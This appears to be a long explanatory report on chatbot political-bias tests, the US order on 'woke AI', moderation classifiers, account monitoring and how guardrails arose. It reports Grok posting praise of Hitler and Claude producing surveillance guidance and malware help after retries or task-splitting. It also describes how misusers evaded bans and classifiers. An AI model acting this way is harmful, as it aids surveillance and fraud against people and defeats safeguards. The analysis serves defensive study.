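| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The comparison with GPT-5 is less certain, because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can make a noticeable difference. All six models are now old, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging today's chatbots.

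The test also measured how often models refused to answer and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

Claude's grades could be biased because some of the answers were its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was only a remark that the issue was complicated. Claude's stricter reading seems right, since a user who asked for an argument got none, but the disagreement shows how much the result can depend on what the grader counts as help.

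Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, but a good score on such a test is no evidence that a chatbot is free of hateful output or stereotypes. Four months before Anthropic published the test, Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X. The score came from a newer model in a different setting, but even the older model might have done well, because writing equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans has little to do with resisting a crowd of neo-Nazis.

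The paired prompts can also penalise accuracy. For example, one prompt might ask for research showing that a policy reduces crime, and its partner for research showing that it increases crime. If the evidence is much stronger on one side, accurate answers will be lopsided. The grader would then have to decide whether the imbalance came from the model's bias or from the evidence.

### The US order against "woke AI"

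The companies published these tests during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", which Fortune (2025) described as context for Anthropic's release. In July 2025, President Trump had signed an order that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

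The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more restrained. It requires models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this last requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor won't comply, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

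One of the order's examples clearly refers to Google's Gemini without naming it. The order says that a major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures because its developers had put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google agrees that the pictures resulted from tuning for diversity, but says it didn't intend the historical inaccuracies.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo issued in December, explains how agencies should apply the order. They must get basic documents from vendors, including the rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and risks, and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for more, such as results from tests with paired political prompts, similar to those Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update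 their purchasing rules. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

There is a reasonable case for the order. A government that uses a chatbot to summarise reports or help citizens claim benefits should want accurate answers, whoever is in power. The order applies only to the government's own purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. It doesn't require any particular political balance, and vendors can meet part of it by being transparent. If the reference to DEI were removed, the neutrality principle would apply equally to a model a company had tuned to praise the president.

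Critics object to both the standard and its enforcement. In an article, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, since it can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The question is fair because the order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, but also "unconscious bias" as a concept and the manipulation of racial representation in a model's output. If a developer retrained a model to stop marking down African American English, the developer could reasonably argue that this reduced discrimination, but an official who disliked the change might call it manipulation.

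In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of unbiased AI but argues that the rules are too weak to achieve it. Vendors largely test their own models, and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's main example is Grok, which remained in wide government use after its posts about white genocide and the Holocaust. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. Hickok's organisation had campaigned against that contract, but the criticism holds regardless. If the administration doesn't apply the standard to a model with Grok's record, vendors have less reason to believe that it will apply the standard to political views they share with the president.

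Chatbots with web search debunked about three quarters of the foreign propaganda claims in NPR's test, so Hickok goes too far in arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining facts. Vendors can at least partly meet a demand for truthfulness, but political neutrality is harder to define.

### Can a chatbot be neutral?

The order and the companies' tests both assume that a chatbot can be politically neutral, or close to it. That requires four things:

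1. Political questions have answers that favour no side.
2. People on different sides can recognise such an answer.
3. Developers can train a model to give it without creating a new slant.
4. The provider leaves the model that way.

The strongest argument for neutral answers separates facts from values. On a factual question, such as how many people crossed a border last year, an accurate answer is neutral even if one party dislikes it. On a question of values, a chatbot can describe each position in terms its supporters would accept. Anthropic calls this passing the "Ideological Turing Test".

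It is hard to decide which questions deserve that treatment. Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI looks for balance where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so someone has to judge whether a consensus exists and which views are legitimate. A chatbot that gave the arguments for and against slavery equal sympathy would strike almost everyone as biased towards slavery. Some opponents of abortion, and some people who regard it as a basic right, see a balanced answer on abortion as biased in the same way. An answer that favours no side is therefore possible for many questions, but not all.

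People can also disagree about whether a factual answer is biased. Grok told users that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's report in Michigan Public treats this as correct and says it has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. A neutral chatbot should presumably give the figures and explain how researchers count such attacks, but someone who distrusts the researchers will still think the answer is slanted.

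Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Its graders were fairly consistent, but that doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans would accept the same answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors that asked users instead, and they overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Asking the public is probably the best way to find out whether people trust a chatbot, but it is a worse way to find out whether they should, because people who believe something false will rate a correct answer as biased.

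Sceptics also argue that training can't remove a slant, only replace it. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told PolitiFact that "all models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences". In an attempt at balance, Anthropic has trained Claude to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive ones. Many people would call that fair, but it is still a view about how to discuss social change. Corrections can also go wrong, as happened when Google tried to correct Gemini for too little diversity and xAI tried to correct Grok for too much deference to the media.

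But these failures don't show that every correction fails. Hall and his coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral in users' eyes, and four of the six models in Anthropic's test scored 94% or more. Google released its image feature without catching pictures that users found within weeks, but that is more a reason to test better than a reason not to try. Blackburn is right that nobody can build a neutral chatbot if "neutral" means having no values at all. But by late 2025 developers had come fairly close to building chatbots that mostly give people on both sides equal help and accurate facts, at least on short questions about American politics.

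Whether it stays that way depends on the provider. Most companies want customers from every party, which gives them a reason to avoid an obvious slant, but an owner with strong political views may have other priorities. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. The Decoder (2025) reported that in July, the newly released Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said an update had stopped this. Businesses that use a model through an API can also give it a political slant. Anthropic doesn't require them to follow its standards of even-handedness, provided they keep to its usage policy.

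Publishing the system prompt makes such steering easier to detect. Because xAI's prompt was public, The Verge could report the "politically incorrect" line on July 7, a day before the worst posts. The report didn't prevent them. xAI later blamed different lines, so disclosure helps only to the extent that it covers everything the product runs on. A published prompt also reveals little about slants that come from training. Anthropic has released the paired prompts and grading instructions for its test, so outsiders can repeat it after each update and check for unannounced changes.

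## Filters and account monitoring around the model

After Grok praised Hitler on X, xAI promised to block hate speech before the chatbot posted it. Companies usually do this with a moderation classifier, which runs outside the model and can therefore stop some of what the model should have refused. Classifiers are much less useful against fraud (filters missed the romance-baiting dialogues, for example), so providers also examine whole accounts.

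### How developers make a classifier

OpenAI described its method for moderating content a few months before it launched ChatGPT, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The method started with five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It separated hateful threats from milder insults and excluded some cases, such as quoting a hateful remark to comment on it.

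People then labelled examples, but useful ones were hard to find. Hateful threats, for instance, made up only 0.017% of the user prompts the team sampled. The team therefore ran an earlier version of the classifier on a large batch of real prompts and picked some with high scores, some with uncertain scores and some at random. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

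Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 for every category, and the company chooses a threshold above which the software flags the text. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless messages.

A classifier of this type has to infer the rule from examples, without seeing it in writing, and may infer the wrong one. An early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently rated the words "black women" as hateful. The team added about 69,000 artificial examples, many of which paired a sentence insulting a group of people with one that applied the same insult to an object, such as a black blanket. The classifier's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

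Meta built its classifier, Llama Guard, from a language model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe training it on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses they collected. The model receives a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation, and its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word serves as the score. Developers can change the list without retraining the model. Llama Guard can also judge the user and the chatbot separately. In one example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is acceptable, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is not.

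OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer approach, in which a reasoning model reads the company's written policy and decides whether a text violates it. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner. The company can change a rule by editing the policy, but the reasoning is slow and, in some launches, took up as much as 16% of the total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a small, fast classifier to pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

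A model that reads the policy can still make the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a strict test in which models had to apply several policies to the same text and get every label right. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of the texts and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b for 46.3%. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

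Anthropic also runs several specially prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude at once, each to detect a particular type of violation while the conversation continues.

### Which harms the categories cover

The published sets of categories cover hate much better than fraud or misinformation.

| Classifier | Hate | Fraud | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 classifier | Yes | No | No |
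| Llama Guard (2023) | Yes, together with violence | Only loosely, under "Criminal Planning" | No |
| OpenAI's current moderation model | Yes | Only loosely, under "illicit" | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | If the developer's policy covers it | If the developer's policy covers it | If the developer's policy covers it |

Llama Guard's "Criminal Planning" category includes arson, kidnapping and theft as examples. OpenAI now lists 13 categories for its moderation model, none of them named for fraud or misinformation. According to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, the "illicit" category covers content that gives advice or instructions. It might therefore cover a guide to stealing card numbers but not a finished scam letter, which gives no advice on committing a crime.

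This gap is partly a matter of priorities, but some harms are also harder to detect from text alone. A slur is usually recognizable from the words, whereas a false news story looks like a true one, and a classifier trained last year has no information about this morning's events. A developer could write a fraud policy for gpt-oss-safeguard in an afternoon, but the model still couldn't verify that a charity exists. The companies may also run unpublished classifiers. Anthropic, for instance, has one for spam.

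### From 200,600 flags to 1,100 accounts

Scammers are rare, so most of a fraud filter's flags are false alarms, as the calculation for the romance-fraud detector showed. Counting the flags on each account can help. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts with 20 conversations each, and that 100 of the accounts belong to scammers who use them for nothing else. The filter flags 30% of scam conversations and 1% of honest ones. (All these figures are invented.)

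The filter flags 600 of the scammers' 2,000 conversations and about 200,000 of the honest users' almost 20 million, so only about 0.3% of its flags are correct. If the provider banned users after a single flag, it would ban nearly one honest user in five.

Now suppose that the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags. If *p* is the chance that the filter flags any one conversation, the chance that an account gets three or more flags is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

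1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ − 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ − 190*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁸

The rule has about a 96% chance of selecting a scammer's account (*p* = 0.3) and about a one in 1,000 chance of selecting an honest user's (*p* = 0.01). It therefore selects about 96 scam accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so nearly 9% of the selected accounts belong to scammers. That share is roughly 30 times higher than before, with the same filter, and a small team could check 1,100 accounts.

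Real providers use similar rules. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its enforcement, says "rules and thresholds" trigger automated actions and reviews. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests developers use its scores to filter content, send a request for review or intervene with accounts that keep submitting flagged material.

The calculation assumes that the filter's errors are independent, so one false alarm doesn't make another more likely for the same person. In practice, the filter would often flag the same honest people repeatedly. A novelist writing about a con man, or a bank employee who trains colleagues to spot fraud, might set it off week after week. If 1,000 of the honest accounts belonged to people like this and the filter flagged 30% of their conversations, the rule would select about 960 more honest accounts, and less than 5% of its selections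 would be correct.

Requiring more flags wouldn't solve this, because novelists and fraud trainers set off the filter as often as scammers do. If the errors were independent, a rule of at least five flags would select about 76 scammers and only one or two other honest users, but also about 760 of the 1,000 novelists and fraud trainers. Someone has to look at what these people are doing to tell them apart from the scammers.

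Scammers could also evade the rule by using more accounts. If they divided their 2,000 conversations among 1,000 accounts, each account would have only two, so none could reach three flags. The operator who produced fake news in Bangladesh was already rotating through 29 accounts, partly to avoid detection.

### What investigators add

Investigators who can show that several accounts belong to one operator can count their flags together. The evidence often comes from outside the conversations. In the case of the French advertising agency, Anthropic traced the shared hosting of about 70 apparently unrelated news sites to a single operator's account. In a phishing case from October 2025, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Operators also reveal identifying details in conversation. Several Iranian propagandists used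 foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

Investigators also have to decide which accounts matter most, and a count of suspicious actions is a poor guide. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model had contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or potential damage was. The score draws on classifiers and on intelligence from inside and outside the company.

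Guru and colleagues found that the number of hacking techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The worst case, a spying campaign that scored 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. The number of techniques is probably a weak guide to risk in fraud too. An investigator should worry more about a single conversation on how to collect victims' deposits than about ten requests to translate flirtatious messages.

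The score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score well above zero even without one of them, such as a known victim. This helps investigators catch a scheme before it harms anyone, but it also means a high score doesn't prove harm.

Tips from other companies started several of the investigations described in earlier sections. Published reports can also prompt investigations. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised the people behind it as the operators of "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have made this connection from its own records alone. Companies also exchange indicators that other platforms can search for, such as web addresses, account names and technical identifiers. Information that OpenAI and Meta shared with each other about scammers led to further investigations and bans.

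After a ban, the provider tries to recognise the operator's habits in new accounts. The Bangladeshi operator's fixed batches, for example, would be easy to spot under another name. Anthropic expected the operator to return and built detection around such habits. Guru and colleagues also say their findings led Anthropic to update its classifiers. But a habit is easier to change than a way of making money, and a scammer who learns what exposed the last account can avoid it next time.

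### Where Claude's safeguards held

Anthropic says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in three linked 2026 surveillance cases from China. In one case, Claude refused a request for a report on people the authorities considered a threat to stability, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for official "control". In another, Claude complied over many sessions and no other safeguard intervened.

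Similarly, Claude refused two Iranian units' explicit requests for propaganda and for profiles of individuals, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for the software that made surveillance possible. When a separate Iranian user was building malware and phishing pages, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but did worse when the user split the same project into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks.

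The classifiers did better in biology. Anthropic reports that they reliably blocked the most dangerous work on viruses, so one researcher switched to older and weaker Claude models, which gave only limited help. A company can describe much of the forbidden biology content in advance, but it can't do this for fraud because most of a scammer's requests are for translations and friendly messages.

None of this gives a success rate, because an operator who gave up after the first refusal probably wouldn't appear among Anthropic's selected cases.

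### Getting around a ban

Closing an account is effective only if the user can't easily get another. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The networks that supply such accounts often serve many organisations, so a scam centre can use the same kind of service, even with less money than Alibaba.

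Providers can make new accounts harder to get. When an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. This should stop many people who rely on disposable email addresses and stolen cards. It may do less against a scam centre with hundreds of workers who each have a real identity.

Resellers cause a different problem because their customers share an account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Three flags on such an account may come from three different people, and a ban punishes all the customers.

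Legitimate developers can avoid this confusion by sending Anthropic an ID for each of their users, as its *API Safeguards Tools* suggests. The IDs are scrambled so that Anthropic can recognise a returning user without learning who that person is. But sending them is optional, and a reseller whose business depends on hiding its customers has no reason to do so.

Operators can also divide a job among several companies' models. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" did this after returning from a ban. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and reported a year later that its operators were using ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into French scripts for news videos about Africa. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a description of a video clip for each, apparently for use with another company's model.

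The finished videos appeared on YouTube and TikTok, but OpenAI could not identify the service that made them. That service may have received only harmless descriptions, with no sign of the political script. If the evidence is split between two companies, neither has much reason to ban the user until one contacts the other.

### Models that no provider monitors

Sharing evidence doesn't help when a scammer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because no provider has conversation records to share. An honest company can download a filter like Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard for free and add it to the model, but a scammer has no reason to do so.

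Banning a user does not always stop the project they used the model for. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to develop a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards and could produce a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design. But the finished system ran on the agency's own computers with a local model, and Anthropic says the ban did not stop its deployment.

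Fraudsters need Claude less than the consultant did, because translating a flirtatious message is easier than engineering a national surveillance system and doesn't require the best model available. Uncensored open-weight models were also unusually helpful in the AI Security Institute's fraud test.

Monitoring still has some value, because scammers need equipment and some skill to run a model themselves, and many would rather use an app. Those who rent computing power also leave a customer record with the hosting company. But if a provider makes its monitoring much stricter, some of the worst users will move to places where nobody can investigate them.

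### What honest users pay

Filters and investigations require software, and sometimes people, to read private conversations. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's usage policy, points out that users' interactions with Claude are therefore not private from the company. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so the loss of privacy is a drawback even if nobody misuses the information.

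Companies can limit how much personal information monitoring exposes. OpenAI's 2022 team masked personal details before using real conversations to improve its classifier, and Anthropic used scrambled user IDs to follow patterns without names. But a provider still has to keep records for weeks to detect a fraud that builds up over weeks, and it needs information about users to link their accounts. In its report on biology cases, Anthropic argues that it needs both account information and data retention to detect misuse.

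Investigators may also read messages from people who never chose the provider, and can learn a lot about them. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot was responsible for sending the data. Anthropic's investigators found internal code and working passwords from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company.

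In the invented example, if the provider automatically bans accounts with three flags, it closes about ten honest accounts for every scammer's. If people review the accounts first, most honest users keep their access, but strangers read the conversations of about 1,000 people who did nothing wrong. Review is the better choice, provided that the reviewers see only what they need, because losing an account can mean losing months of work.

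These errors affect some groups more than others. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could give higher hate scores to texts containing the word "gay", and warned that such tools may wrongly flag discussions of groups that are often targets of hate. Only about 5% of their training examples were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. A newer classifier may do better, but a company can't know this without testing it on each language and group separately.

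A fraud filter could flag the people it is supposed to protect, because someone who asks ChatGPT whether a suspicious message is a scam may paste scam text into the chat. With millions of such checks a month, even a low error rate would affect many people. Judging the user's question and the chatbot's answer separately, as Llama Guard can, should help, because an answer that warns against paying is strong evidence that the user is not the scammer.

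People who lose an account can appeal, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include a section on warnings and appeals. Anthropic has overturned some bans, so appeals sometimes work. They are less useful against milder interventions. Anthropic can respond to a flag by adding instructions that change Claude's answer, and ConductAtlas objects that this can happen without notice. A novelist who asks Claude for a con man's letter and gets an oddly timid one may blame the model's writing and never learn that a filter was involved.

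## Which guardrails were prompted by misuse

Companies added some chatbot guardrails in response to misuse. Others existed before anyone had misused a chatbot on a large scale, and companies have removed some guardrails while misuse continued.

### Three tests

To check whether a particular incident led to a particular guardrail, one can ask three questions:

- Timing: did the guardrail come after the incident?
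- Stated reason: did the provider name the incident as its reason?
- Fit: would the guardrail have prevented the incident, or at least made it harder?

Timing alone is weak evidence that misuse prompted a guardrail, because companies change their products so often that some new guardrail follows almost every incident. A company's stated reason is better evidence, although the company may leave out less flattering reasons. It also helps to check whether the guardrail addresses the misuse, since a company may respond to a scandal with an unrelated measure.

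In August 2024, Grok gave users wrong ballot deadlines for several US states. After state election officials complained, X began sending people with election questions to the official site Vote.gov. Another chatbot, "Dean.Bot", imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the 2024 Democratic presidential nomination. A group supporting Phillips commissioned it, and it ran on an OpenAI model. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the developer's account for breaking its rules on campaigning and impersonation.

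A link is strong if it passes all three tests, weak if it passes some but at least one of the others is unclear, and unsupported if the guardrail came before the incident or the provider never connected the two.

| Incident | Guardrail | Came after? | Stated reason? | Fits? | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft withdrew Tay and set out to fix the weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
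| Tay, 2016 | OpenAI's hate classifier, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Unsupported |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Google paused pictures of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Grok's voting answers, 2024 | X sent users to Vote.gov | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Weak |
| "Dean.Bot", 2024 | OpenAI closed the developer's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| "Dean.Bot", 2024 | OpenAI's rule against campaign content | No | No | Yes | Unsupported |
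| Five influence operations, 2026 | Anthropic built new detections | Yes | Yes | Probably | Strong |
| Dating-app network, 2026 | Anthropic strengthened its safeguards | Yes | In general terms | Unclear | Weak |

Gemini's images and Grok's voting answers were malfunctions, so they can't show that misuse prompted a guardrail, however strong the link between the incident and the guardrail. That link is probably stronger in Grok's case than the table suggests, because the redirect was close to what the officials had asked for, although news of it came mainly from those officials.

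"Dean.Bot" led OpenAI to enforce an existing rule rather than make a new one. More than two years earlier, when OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, it already prohibited content meant to influence the political process or "to be used for campaigning purposes". The misuse was also mild, since the chatbot told users that it was an AI.

The new detections are the clearest case of misuse leading to a guardrail. Anthropic says it built them around the behaviour of the operators in the Central African, French, Bangladeshi, Kenyan and Emirati cases. It has understandably not published how they work or what they have caught since, so outsiders can't check how well they match that behaviour.

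Anthropic also says it used what it learned from every case in its report to strengthen its safeguards. But for the dating apps, it describes only issuing bans and sharing information with other companies. It adds that its general detection of account abuse often catches accounts like the studio's.

Most of the strong links between misuse and guardrails concern narrow measures, such as closing one account or recognising one operator's habits. They don't explain why chatbots have classifiers or refusal training at all.

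### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, but did not release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Scammers and propagandists have since used chatbots for all of these, but at the time nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could misuse the full model because they did not have it.

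OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the version published in February was 8% of the size of the full model, and the next, in May, was about a quarter. OpenAI released a version half the full size in August. Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers studied what people could do with the model.

OpenAI reported the results when it released the full model that November. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size model and 6.07 for the quarter-size one. OpenAI said the small gain over the half-size model made it more inclined to release the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and two other ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector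 that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use by itself.

OpenAI knew that misuse was possible, but said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. In August, it had said that malicious use of the half-size model could change its plan to publish the full one. OpenAI therefore treated misuse as a reason to keep a guardrail it had introduced in advance.

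Critics at the time called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. Describing a model as too dangerous to release does attract press coverage, and OpenAI may have wanted that, but it also spent nine months collecting evidence relevant to the decision. The episode looks more like foresight than a reaction to misuse.

OpenAI anticipated misuse by looking at how other people had misused older tools. Its 2019 announcement cited political actors who already used fake accounts and teams of trolls, as well as faked images and video. This supports a weaker version of the common explanation, that the abuse of social media helped prompt guardrails for chatbots that did not exist yet.

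### Reviewing apps before launch

OpenAI introduced its next major guardrail in June 2020, when it gave selected developers access to GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2020) said that disinformation had been one of its main concerns about GPT-2, and that such misuse is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. With an API, the company could cut off access for people who misused the model. OpenAI also chose an API because it wanted revenue and because most developers could not have afforded to run such a large model themselves.

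Developers had to pass a review before their apps could go live, in which OpenAI asked who would use the app, how risky it was and how they planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered an app especially open to abuse if people could easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt. ChatGPT, released about two years later, lets people do much the same thing. OpenAI suggested making apps safer by filtering content, restricting topics, limiting output length or having a person check the output.

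OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output to prevent misuse it anticipated. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company worried about long texts because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. Later operators produced both long articles and short posts, as the French agency's articles and the Kenyan tweets show.

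### What the first abusers changed

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it hadn't prepared for. Its rules and detection had focused on risks it had predicted, such as misleading political content and malware, but people also used the model to advertise dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI says it changed its detection and response as a result, and admits that it was slower to act when it had no clear policy on a type of misuse.

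This is good evidence that misuse changed the guardrails, since OpenAI had little reason to invent something that reflects poorly on its predictions. But the company doesn't say which case led to which rule or filter. The medical spam may have led to a new classifier, a clearer policy or just a list of banned accounts.

The same account gives a different origin for one of the most important guardrails, training on people's ratings. OpenAI used this training for its InstructGPT models, which followed users' intentions better than GPT-3 and were less likely to produce harmful text. OpenAI says it developed the models to make progress on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Customers then overwhelmingly preferred them. Abuse of GPT-3 may have made the work more urgent, but OpenAI doesn't give it as the reason.

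Other guardrails also turned out to be useful to customers. Limits on how many requests a developer could send were meant to curb spam and misleading content, but they also helped developers control their spending. A company would therefore have reason to keep these limits even if the spam stopped.

### Guardrails that companies removed

If misuse were the main cause of guardrails, companies should rarely remove them while the misuse continues. OpenAI has done so at least twice.

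In March 2023, OpenAI stopped reviewing developers' apps before launch. Its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists this among changes made in response to customers' feedback and says that better automated monitoring had made it possible. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reports that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of apps, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as saying it had been working out how to become "super friendly to developers".

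The safety and commercial reasons are compatible and both predict the same decision, but a company will usually give the safety reason in its announcement, so a provider's stated reason needs to be read with care. The high approval rate doesn't show whether the review was useful, because the review may have caught very little or may have discouraged fraudsters from applying. OpenAI could have checked how many of the apps it later banned would have failed the old review, but it hasn't published such a figure. Questions about an app's users and risks might have exposed an operator like the dating-app studio, although a studio that deceived app stores could also have lied to a model provider.

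The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess dangerous abilities in new models, covered persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, each graded on a scale from low to critical. According to OpenAI, the other three were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), tracks only three areas, and persuasion isn't one of them. Persuasion also isn't on its list of areas for further research, which includes models deliberately underperforming on tests.

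OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its document on how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, and called AI's persuasive abilities in politics "still a contested issue".

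There is a reasonable case for moving persuasion out of the framework. A test of how persuasive a model is can't predict whether an operator will find an audience, which was the main obstacle for most influence operations. Investigators can find real operations, but only after people have started using the model. The change therefore gave up an early warning, even if the remaining measures were more useful day to day.

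The timing doesn't fit the common explanation, because OpenAI had been publishing reports on misuse since around February 2024, over a year before it dropped persuasion from the framework. Two months before the change, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had promised users freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. OpenAI seems to have been responding to complaints about excessive caution as well as to misuse.

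### 83,000 reviews of moving companies

Companies also add guardrails because the law requires them. The case of Rytr, an American AI writing tool, shows how easily such a requirement can disappear. Rytr offered 43 types of text, including "Testimonial & Review". A user who entered little more than "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better and shed less.

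The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Rytr in September 2024 of giving people the means to deceive shoppers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Customers who paid $29 a month for unlimited output could generate as many reviews as they wanted.

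The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) pointed out that the FTC did not allege that anyone had published any of these reviews or been deceived by them. Rytr had discontinued the feature by then. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 3–2 in December 2024 for a settlement that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. The settlement therefore mainly kept the feature from coming back.

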